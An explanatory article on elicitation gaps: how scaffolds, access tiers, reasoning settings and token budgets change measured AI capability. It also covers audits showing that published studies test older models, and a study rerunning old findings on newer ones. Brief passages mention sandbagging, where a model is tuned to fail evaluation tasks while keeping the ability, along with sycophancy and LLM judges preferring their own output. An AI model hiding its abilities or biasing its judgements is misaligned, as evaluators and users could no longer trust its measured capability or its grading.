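# Elicitation gaps: how access tier and scaffolding change measured AI capability

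## What a capability score measures and what an elicitation gap is

A capability score is an AI system's result on a fixed set of tasks, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of broken programs it repairs. News reports and research papers usually attach the score to a *model*, a trained network that takes in text and produces more text, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. But nobody can test a network by itself. A tester has to reach it through some product, choose its settings, write the instructions, and decide whether it may use tools and when it must stop. *Elicitation* is the work of making those choices well, so that the test shows what the model can do. An *elicitation gap* is the score the model would get in the strongest configuration available minus the score it got in the configuration tested.

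Suppose a program of forty files has a bug, and a model must fix it so that the program's tests pass. A user of a free chatbot without tools pastes in one file and the error message, and the model writes a corrected file. It cannot open the other thirty-nine files or run the tests, so it fails the task if it guesses wrong about any of those files. A developer then runs the same model inside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent software carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the output, so the model can search the whole project, run the tests, read the new error and try again twenty times. If the chatbot attempt fails and the agent attempt passes, each result describes the model in one setup, and neither is the model's definitive score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim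 that omits how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing setup.

### The parts of a configuration

A *configuration* is everything besides the model that affects a score. It includes the *access route*, which is how a tester reaches the model: through the chatbot website or app, the developer's API, or another company's hosting. An API (application programming interface) lets programs send requests to the model and offers more settings than a chatbot does.

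Companies also offer their models in *tiers*, which can mean either free and paid subscriptions or smaller and larger models in one family, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, or Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Paying for a subscription may get a user a different model or only looser limits on the same one. If a study identifies its subject only as "ChatGPT", readers can't tell which model it tested.

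A *reasoning mode* is a setting that lets a model write out intermediate work before it answers, often with adjustable effort. Models read and write text in word pieces called *tokens*, and another setting, the *token budget*, limits how many a model may use in one attempt. Budgets have grown greatly. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, allowed 500,000 tokens per task in one experiment and described that budget as generous (METR, 2024). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, finds that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

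The coding agent in the example is a *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. It runs in a loop, first sending the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

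The tasks usually come from a *benchmark*, a published collection with a scoring rule. In the AXRP interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, who works at METR, said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while an evaluation in METR's sense is more like a protocol for running the tasks and judging how much the result proves. Two teams can therefore report results on the same benchmark after running quite different tests.

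### Time horizons

Most benchmarks produce a percentage. METR also reports capability in minutes and hours, using the *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

The calculation, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (Where it has no reliable times it uses estimates.) It then runs the model in a scaffold on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve gives the model's probability of success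 as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log t))),

where a and b are the values that best match the model's record of successes and failures. The probability is one half where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, but it did not have an even chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

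The time-horizon measure has limits that affect any elicitation gap expressed in hours. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A scaffold that multiplies a weak model's horizon by ten may therefore be a smaller improvement than one that triples a strong model's. Some horizons are also now too long for the existing tasks to measure well. METR regards measurements above 16 hours on the task set it adopted in January 2026 as unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)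 reports that abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

### The gap as a subtraction

Let S(m, c) be the score of model m in configuration c on a fixed set of tasks. Let c\* be the strongest available configuration, and let m\* be the *frontier* model, the most capable one publicly available on the date in question. A test of an ordinary model in an ordinary configuration can then fall short of the frontier in two ways:

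configuration gap = S(m, c\*) − S(m, c)

model gap = S(m\*, c\*) − S(m, c\*)

"Configuration gap" is another name for the elicitation gap. Adding the two lines cancels S(m, c\*) and leaves S(m\*, c\*) − S(m, c), the full difference between the reported score and the best score public AI could achieve.

In an invented example, a researcher gives a small, free model 100 coding tasks through a chatbot with reasoning switched off, and it solves 30. With reasoning on, a good scaffold and a large token budget, the same model would solve 52 and the frontier model would solve 81. The configuration gap is 52 − 30 = 22 percentage points and the model gap is 81 − 52 = 29 points, for a total of 51. A reader who took 30% as a measure of what AI can do would underestimate it by 51 points, of which better testing of the same model would have recovered only 22.

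Gringras and Salahshoor similarly divide the shortfall in published research into temporal lag (the tested model is older than the frontier), tier lag (a stronger model in the same family was already out) and missing information about settings. Temporal lag and tier lag both belong to the model gap. Missing information prevents readers from working out how large the configuration gap might be, but it does not itself lower the score.

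An elicitation gap has to be measured on a fixed set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its task suite and testing software, even though the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance, so the difference between the two figures is not an elicitation gap.

The term c\* is harder to define, because the best scaffold for one model may be a poor one for another. It has to mean the best configuration for whichever model is being tested. The two gaps still add up to the total, because the middle term is the tested model's own best score, which cancels. But how the total divides between them can depend on whether one upgrades the model or the configuration first.

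A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows when they have found c\*. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, acknowledges in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and cannot establish an upper bound on capability by testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says it is extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or under-elicit capabilities. In practice c\* is the best configuration anyone has tried, so a measured gap is a lower bound on the real one. The measurement also needs a date, because scaffolding methods might improve radically after a developer has finished testing, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns.

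The strongest configuration, c\*, can depend on a resource limit. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, writes an agent's score as a function s(x) of expenditure x, which can be money, tokens or time. If s(x) flattens out early, any configuration on the flat part counts as the strongest. If s(x) keeps rising, there is no strongest configuration without a limit on x, and the size of the elicitation gap depends on that limit. AISI describes capability as "not a single score but a curve over test-time compute", meaning the computing power a model uses while it works on a task.

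Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, also makes the definition hard to apply because it changes the model itself. Evaluators count it as elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already had, but it can also teach a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) observes that both can start from the same low score and end in a higher one. The scores alone can't distinguish them. METR's 2024 guidelines offer a working rule that sorts failures by how hard they are to fix. Under these guidelines, evaluators should correct for "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions or a refusal that a little training would remove. They should try to reduce "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, on practice tasks, then count whatever remains against the model. METR called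 these recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall neatly into these groups.

### Three questions that need different configurations

Whether an elicitation gap is a flaw in a test depends on whether the tester wants to know what a system can do at its best, what a typical user gets from it, or which of two models is better.

Safety evaluators mostly want to know what a system can do at its best. In its guidelines, METR aims to measure the capabilities that someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work, and tells evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use the highest-performing one. One reason is that a thief or a company employee could modify the model. Another is that a widely available model will have many users trying different approaches. METR adds that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the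 particular tasks in the evaluation while keeping the underlying ability, and that active elicitation makes this harder to do. For this purpose, testing a configuration below c\* underestimates the system's capability, and the elicitation gap is the size of the underestimate.

A study of what patients learn when they type symptoms into a free chatbot should use the configuration those patients have: the free tier, default settings and a plainly worded question. Adding a scaffold and a large token budget would make the answer worse, because it would describe a product they do not use. The result becomes misleading when people generalize it to AI as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini with no reasoning and no tools. In the abstract, the finding is that language models fail at diagnosis, and the newspaper headline is "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The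 measurement could be sound for that product in that setup, but it would be poor evidence about what AI can do in diagnosis.

There are at least two fair ways to compare two models. A tester can give both the same budget, which METR's review describes as the usual practice, or let each keep working until its score levels off. The two methods can give different results. AISI has found that fixed budgets systematically underestimate agents, especially newer models, so an equal budget can put the newer model at a disadvantage. But there are also good reasons to set a limit. METR's review cites an AISI test in which, without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate their time horizons. Even with equal budgets, testers may put more effort into one model than the other. In its 2024 experiment, METR developed its scaffolds mostly for GPT-4 and reused them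 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it acknowledged that this might have exaggerated the difference between the two.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of an elicitation gap is older than the term. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that some improvements made after training raised capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The finding was mainly about AI progress, but it also implied that a capability score taken before such improvements would soon be out of date.

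METR's guide to testing autonomous capabilities offers advice on getting a meaningful estimate "given the potential for elicitation gaps". In March 2024, METR published a first attempt to measure their effect, using agents built on GPT-4. It wanted evaluators to add a safety margin to their results and needed to know how large that margin should be.

The "evals gap" that Apollo Research described in November 2024 is different from an elicitation gap. Apollo defined it as the possibility that the number and quality of evaluations needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace the evaluations that exist. Its essay lists under-elicitation as one of several unsolved problems, along with thin coverage of risks and the months of work needed to build a good test suite. Gringras and Salahshoor present Apollo's term more narrowly, as the difference between what models can do and what a naive tester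 observes.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2025, defines elicitation experiments as those designed to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, in order to understand its capabilities. Its examples include tools, scaffolds, prompts that encourage a model to break a task into steps, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks.

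### Contamination and noise

Two other problems can make a score differ from a model's ability, and better elicitation fixes neither. The first is data contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on the test questions or their answers. Contamination raises the score and weak elicitation lowers it, so the two errors can offset each other and leave a score that looks about right. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies of ChatGPT and found that researchers had exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor). Before evaluators discard a high score, METR asks them in its guidelines to look for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation of a known solution, or a working program written without the debugging the task should have required.

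Random noise can move a score in either direction. The same model in the same configuration may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so METR runs each task six times. Its move to new testing software shows how easily noise can be mistaken for an elicitation gap. METR measured five models on the same tasks under the old software, Vivaria, and the new, Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. Sonnet's difference is larger, but its 95% confidence interval under Inspect ran from 71 to 437 minutes. When METR compared scores task by task, it reported no significant difference for Sonnet but found that o3 and GPT-4o did better under Vivaria by a statistically significant margin. METR considered this reasonable evidence that o3 and GPT-4o were somewhat sensitive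 to the scaffold. On the enlarged task set, however, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

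## How far published studies lag behind the best available models

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model tested in each of thousands of papers with the best model the public could have used at the time. Their audit first appeared in May 2026. The September version, which has different figures, puts the median paper 10.45 points behind the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. But most papers don't give their testing dates, so this median relies heavily on estimates. Among papers that do give them, the median gap is 3.52 points.

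### How the audit works

The audit began with a search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". The search returned 112,303 English-language records from January 2022 to April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, screened each title and abstract for papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or programming, and reported a numerical result. That left 18,574 papers, about a third of them on medicine.

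The AI reader also listed the models each paper had tested. If a paper tested several, Gringras and Salahshoor kept the one with the highest index score, so a paper comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 counts as a paper on GPT-4.

They also needed the date of each test. They told the AI reader to search the full text of the 4,766 papers they could process for a test date, and to reject stand-ins such as the submission date. It found 872 usable dates. For all other papers, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release day if that was later. The gap is the index score of the best model available on the test date minus the score of the paper's own best model. They could calculate it for 12,668 papers. Nearly all the others listed no model with an index score.

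To check the AI reader, the two researchers independently coded a sample by hand. They named the same main model in only 72% of the 177 papers that both considered eligible. Their registered plan required them to halt at that level of agreement, but they continued and later replaced the coders' judgement with the highest-score rule. The choice of rule affects the result somewhat. Using each paper's furthest-behind model instead raises the median gap to 14.01 points.

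The search also missed papers with none of its terms in the title. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated from a random sample that it caught about 60% of the eligible papers in two closely related topics. If anything, the missed papers seemed slightly further from the frontier.

### What a point on the index means

An easy benchmark can't separate two strong models, and a hard one can't separate two weak ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks, using a statistical method that schools use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

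expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability (its index score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the available results.

A one-point difference on the index changes the expected score more on some benchmarks than on others. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. A model at 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, where α is smaller, the same ten points raise the expected score only from 39% to 59%. On a test that both models nearly always pass, their expected scores would be almost the same.

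The index's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a model 10.45 points behind the frontier would have about a quarter of the frontier model's horizon. Gringras and Salahshoor compare the median gap with the 7.9-point step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model in a higher tier. The gap is about 1.3 times as large as that step.

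Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. That score approximates S(m, c\*), the model's score in its strongest configuration. The audit's points therefore measure only the model gap. If researchers tested GPT-4o with a poor prompt and no tools, their result fell further short of the frontier than the audit records.

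The index also reduces many abilities to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the underlying method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. They found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A model ten points behind overall might have a smaller or larger gap on legal questions.

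Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93, with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. Averaging over thousands of papers does not remove this error, because the same few models appear in many of them. A median gap of two or three points is therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference than a gap of ten.

### How large the gap is

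Half of the papers fell between 1.12 and 16.72 points behind the frontier, and about 17% had tested the frontier model itself. The median gap was 10.45 points, or roughly ten months of progress, since the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. A statistical test overwhelmingly rejected a gap of zero, but by the study's own account this was close to inevitable, because the frontier is by definition the top score.

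The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45), because researchers moved to better models at only about two thirds of the frontier's pace. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. In 2023 the most common model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 was already available. GPT-4 became the most common model in 2024, and was probably still close to the frontier when most of the tests were run. It remained the most common until the autumn of 2025, while the frontier advanced.

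Some papers are much further behind. In 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older, including papers that named the model only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor could score 983 of these papers and found a median gap of 29.35 points. The median gap also varies by field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

The gap also keeps growing after a study tests its model. A paper that used GPT-5 in August 2025 was studying a frontier model, which scored 150. By June 2026, GPT-5 was 11 points behind Claude Fable 5, which had scored 161, according to the news site ProPakistani.

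### Lag in time and lag in tier

The model gap combines temporal lag and tier lag. Gringras and Salahshoor count tier lag only if a higher-scoring model from the same family was already available at the time of the test and was released within 90 days of the tested model. They treat the rest as temporal lag.

Suppose a paper tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was the frontier. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.63 points behind, all of it tier lag, and the researcher could have closed the whole gap then by switching to GPT-4, another OpenAI model. A later paper on GPT-3.5 Turbo might be 29 points behind, with the same 12.63 points of tier lag and about 17 points of temporal lag. Switching to GPT-4 would have closed less than half of that gap.

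Among the 4,014 papers with a qualifying stronger sibling, the median tier gap was 12.63 points. A paper entered this group only if the sibling had a higher score, so the gap had to be positive. The median therefore measures how many points researchers gave up when a better sibling was available, not whether they tend to choose lower tiers.

Even the median tier gap of 12.63 points comes largely from one comparison. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the audit's data put their releases exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 makes it 91 days, which would disqualify the pair. With that date corrected, the median tier gap falls to 8.54 points. Many people would also call GPT-4 a new generation rather than a higher tier of GPT-3.5, though in 2023 the two models also distinguished paid from free ChatGPT. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combination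 of benchmarks, the median tier gap is zero, for reasons the audit does not establish. The 12.63-point figure is therefore a poor guide to what researchers lose today by choosing a smaller model.

### How well the headline figure holds up

The median gap changes a great deal with two assumptions: when the researchers ran their tests, and which model they meant by "ChatGPT".

| Assumption | Median gap (index points) |
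|---|---|
| Main analysis: undated tests took place 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scored papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| Without papers that mention "ChatGPT" with no version | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time, free or paid | 2.21 |

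If researchers tested a model a year before publication but the audit assumes six months, the audit may compare that model with ones that did not exist at the time of the test. Papers that state their test dates avoid this problem. Their median gap is only about a third of the headline figure, or between three and four months of frontier progress. In at least a quarter of these papers, researchers had tested the frontier model.

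One explanation is that the assumed delay of 180 days between testing and publication is too short. If undated tests took place a year before publication, the whole corpus gives nearly the same median as the dated papers. Another is that researchers who record their test dates also choose newer models. The dated papers aren't representative of the literature, since 28% of the medical papers with readable full text state a date, compared with 5% of the coding papers. The audit data aren't enough to separate the two explanations, so 10.45 is better treated as an estimate based on one reasonable assumption than as a measurement. The direction is more certain than the size, because the median gap and its yearly growth stayed positive under every delay tested, while the growth ranged from 6.03 points a year with no delay to 1.83 with a year's delay.

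The second assumption affects 1,897 papers whose main model is "ChatGPT" with no version. Gringras and Salahshoor scored all of them as GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 189 cases the full text named the actual OpenAI model, which was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 and equal to it in 70. The default therefore tends to understate the models these papers used, though correcting the 189 leaves the overall median unchanged. The most generous assumption, that everyone used the best model ChatGPT offered, overstates them. Of 75 papers that tested after GPT-4o came out and named their model in the full text, 46 used an older model.

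Gringras and Salahshoor also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. If so, outdated models might explain much of the pessimism in the literature. The data did not support the prediction. After adjustment for field, year and journal, negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than positive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Journal papers alone fit the prediction and arXiv preprints showed the opposite pattern, but these results were among 14 checks with no correction for multiple comparisons. Both groups still tested models behind the frontier, so a negative finding may well be out of date, but it is no more likely than a positive one to come from an especially old model.

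### What papers report and what they conclude

Of the 4,757 full texts that the AI reader searched successfully for a date, 877 (18.4%) state when the test took place. Among 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) say whether it was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Where these settings apply, 71.9% of full texts describe their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% describe their use of tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to reduce such omissions.

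They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. The AI reader flagged only about 42%, but it missed about a quarter of the general conclusions in 231 papers that were also coded by hand, so they corrected the total upwards. The two human coders did not fully agree on what counts as general, and the estimate is 50.2% or 58.6% depending on whose labels are used. The odds of a general conclusion rose by about 23% with each publication year.

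Gringras and Salahshoor found that 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) fail on capability, elicitation and interpretation together. The papers come from medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, fields where Gringras and Salahshoor expected a human comparison. A paper fails on capability if it is at least 12 points behind the frontier, roughly the average step between model generations. It fails on elicitation if it omits whether reasoning was on, omits whether the model had tools, or tests without a scaffold or extra reasoning effort when the model's family already had a scaffolded result. It fails on interpretation if it both lacks a human comparison and draws a general conclusion.

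The 8.9% figure depends on the definitions even more than the median gap does. It rises to 36.8% if either interpretive fault is enough for a failure, but only one paper in 9,434 fails if all three elicitation faults are required. Two of those three faults are omissions from the text, so a paper can fail whether its researchers left reasoning off or turned it on without reporting it. The 8.9% is therefore not the share of papers that tested a model badly.

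### Audits of the medical literature

Three other audits examined medical papers. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, only 19 of these were prospective randomised trials, and 65.7% of the models tested came from OpenAI. Chen's team looked mainly at how realistic the tests were, which the index can't measure. A study can use the frontier model but test it on a task that doesn't resemble clinical work.

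Ko and colleagues (2025) checked 159 papers from leading medical journals against a reporting checklist. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's summary, 96.9% reported the model version, 50.9% the date of the queries, just under half the exact prompt, 15.1% how they handled random variation in the answers, and 6.3% whether the model had web access. The rate for dates is well above the 28% among medical papers in *Frontier Lag*, plausibly because Ko's team sampled only top journals. Still, about half of the papers gave no query date, so readers can't tell which models were available at the time of the test.

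The closest comparison is *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), which gathered 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. About half had a title or abstract that named a model with a known release date. For these, the study measured the time from the newest named model's release to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the spring of 2026.

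Part of that rise was unavoidable, because a model that gets no further releases becomes a quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the average age would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept the 2023 mix of models. Moving to newer models offset about 56% of the expected increase. *Frontier Lag* shows a similar pattern in capability points, with researchers updating their models too slowly to keep up. Neither audit replicates the other, however, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured a model's age at publication, which includes any delay in publishing, while *Frontier Lag* measured its distance from the frontier at the estimated time of the test.

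Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found that the most rigorous studies used the oldest models. The median randomised trial used a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, and only half specified the version.

They attribute this to the choice of model rather than the time trials take, because trials lagged no more than other studies when both tested families still receiving updates. But this comparison covers only 22 trials, and the way they date models weakens it because it can hide slow research or make it look like a poor choice of model. They treat a study of GPT-4 as if it had tested the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, whichever version the researchers had used. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 and took two years to appear would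 therefore seem much more current than it was. A trial that started with GPT-3.5 when that model was current would count as a study of a discontinued family by the time it came out.

### Why researchers test older models

Gringras and Salahshoor discuss publication delay, cost and limited access as possible causes of the gap, but do not say how much of it each explains. Habit is another possible cause.

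The median gap is 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for arXiv preprints. Slow peer review should not explain this difference if the test dates are right, because the audit measures the gap at the time of the test. But when a paper doesn't give a test date, the audit assumes a 180-day delay between testing and publication for journal papers and preprints alike. This overstates the gap for a journal paper that took a year to publish and understates it for a preprint posted within weeks, so some of the difference may come from the assumption. Journal papers and preprints also cover different kinds of research.

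Researchers now change models faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of models released in 2019 peaked about four years after release, and use of those from 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. Eighteen months is still a long time at the frontier's recent pace, but Trišović counted papers by publication year, so her figures include publication delays. Delay alone less convincingly explains the 207 papers from 2025 and 2026 that explicitly name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 as their best model, at least 21 months after GPT-4 came out. Some of those researchers may have had a good reason, such as keeping results comparable with earlier work. Trišović points out that researchers have to check their method again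 each time they change models, which is harder for those with less money.

There is less direct evidence on cost and access. In Trišović's data, models available through an API attracted more use than others released in the same year, but the statistical evidence was weak. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to account for researchers' affiliations, as a rough indicator of access, but their final data did not include them. They also planned to compare each paper with the best affordable model, to see how much of the gap remained after accounting for cost, but did not do so because they had no record of past API prices.

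## Whether findings from older models hold on newer ones

A finding about an older model may still hold for newer ones, but confirming it requires rerunning the test. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 newer models to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models. By September 2026, 22 of the 50 effects had largely disappeared, 17 had weakened, and 11 had persisted or grown stronger.

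### How the shelf-life study works

The claims come from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, according to *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. They cover problems ranging from reasoning errors and cultural biases to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Eight developers released the 20 models between July 2024 and September 2026. The models vary in size and include both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

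For each claim, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on the whole panel and fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

relative effect size e = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper, and an e of 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a claim *expired* if no more than a fifth of the effect remains (e ≤ 0.2).

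| Verdict | Claims | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Mostly capability failures, such as miscounting letters, errors in arithmetic in other bases and fabricated citations |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failures on questions that combine two facts, invented names of software packages, some social biases, susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) |
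| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

Queen and Zou also estimated when the trend line crossed the one-fifth mark for each expired claim. Gubailovsky gives the average as about 16 months after publication. The shortest-lived effect, a habit of reasoning at length about simple arithmetic, lasted about six weeks. The average leaves out the 28 claims that haven't expired, some of which are only a year old, so the typical finding probably lasts longer than 16 months.

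### An expired claim: fabricated citations

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invented citations. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou's study, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that frontier models have a fabrication rate at or near zero.

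If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, the claim expires when the trend line falls to 11%, a fifth of 55%. But a literature review with one fake reference in nine would still be useless. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model's references needs to know its current error rate more than whether the claim has expired. That rate varies by model, and Queen and Zou found that some recent models still fabricate citations.

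Fake references also remain common in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. This is compatible with the rerun, because Yin counted the errors that reached papers, whichever models people had used. That total can rise even if each new model makes fewer errors, as long as enough people start using models to write.

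### A strengthened claim: judges that prefer their own output

Researchers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. Self-preference is the tendency of such a judge to favour its own answers. Suppose human raters consider a model's answers and a rival's equally good. An unbiased judge would choose its own answer half the time. If an older model chose its own 60% of the time and a newer one does so 65% of the time, the bias has grown from 10 points to 15, and e is 1.5. (These numbers are invented.)

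Self-preference is harder to measure than fabricated citations because a newer model may write better answers than its rivals, in which case it is right to prefer its own. A test needs an independent measure of answer quality. Without one, a rerun that kept comparing new models' answers with a 2023 model's would show apparent bias growing with every release.

### Which findings fade and which last

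Most of the expired claims describe mistakes on questions with a checkable answer, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Developers can measure these mistakes and train models to stop making them. A skewed preference is harder to train away because there may be no agreed answer to train towards.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models share human researchers' taste in ideas and citations, found that 2025 models matched the human choices far less well than people did. Its conclusions about judgement also held after 2026 models were added. The newer models matched the human choices somewhat better on citations (28%, up from 22%) but worse on ideas (14%, down from 26%).

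There are many exceptions, however. Model judges' preference for longer answers has weakened, and an earlier preference for AI-written abstracts has reversed. Only three of the ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened. Claims about reasoning (5 of 9) and about sycophancy and deception (6 of 11) expired more often than the rest (11 of 30), but with so few claims, the difference could easily be due to chance.

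Other failures depend on when a model's training data ends. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell real references from fake ones. Most models wrongly flagged many more real papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have more recent training data, did not. Newer models might still have this problem with papers from 2027, even though a rerun on the original papers would suggest they had overcome it.

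### Problems with the method

Queen and Zou chose widely cited claims, which are probably not typical. Developers know about famous failures and have a reason to fix them, so obscure failures might last longer. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, said that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Even if the 50 claims were a random sample of all findings, the 95% confidence interval around the 44% would run from about 31% to 58%.

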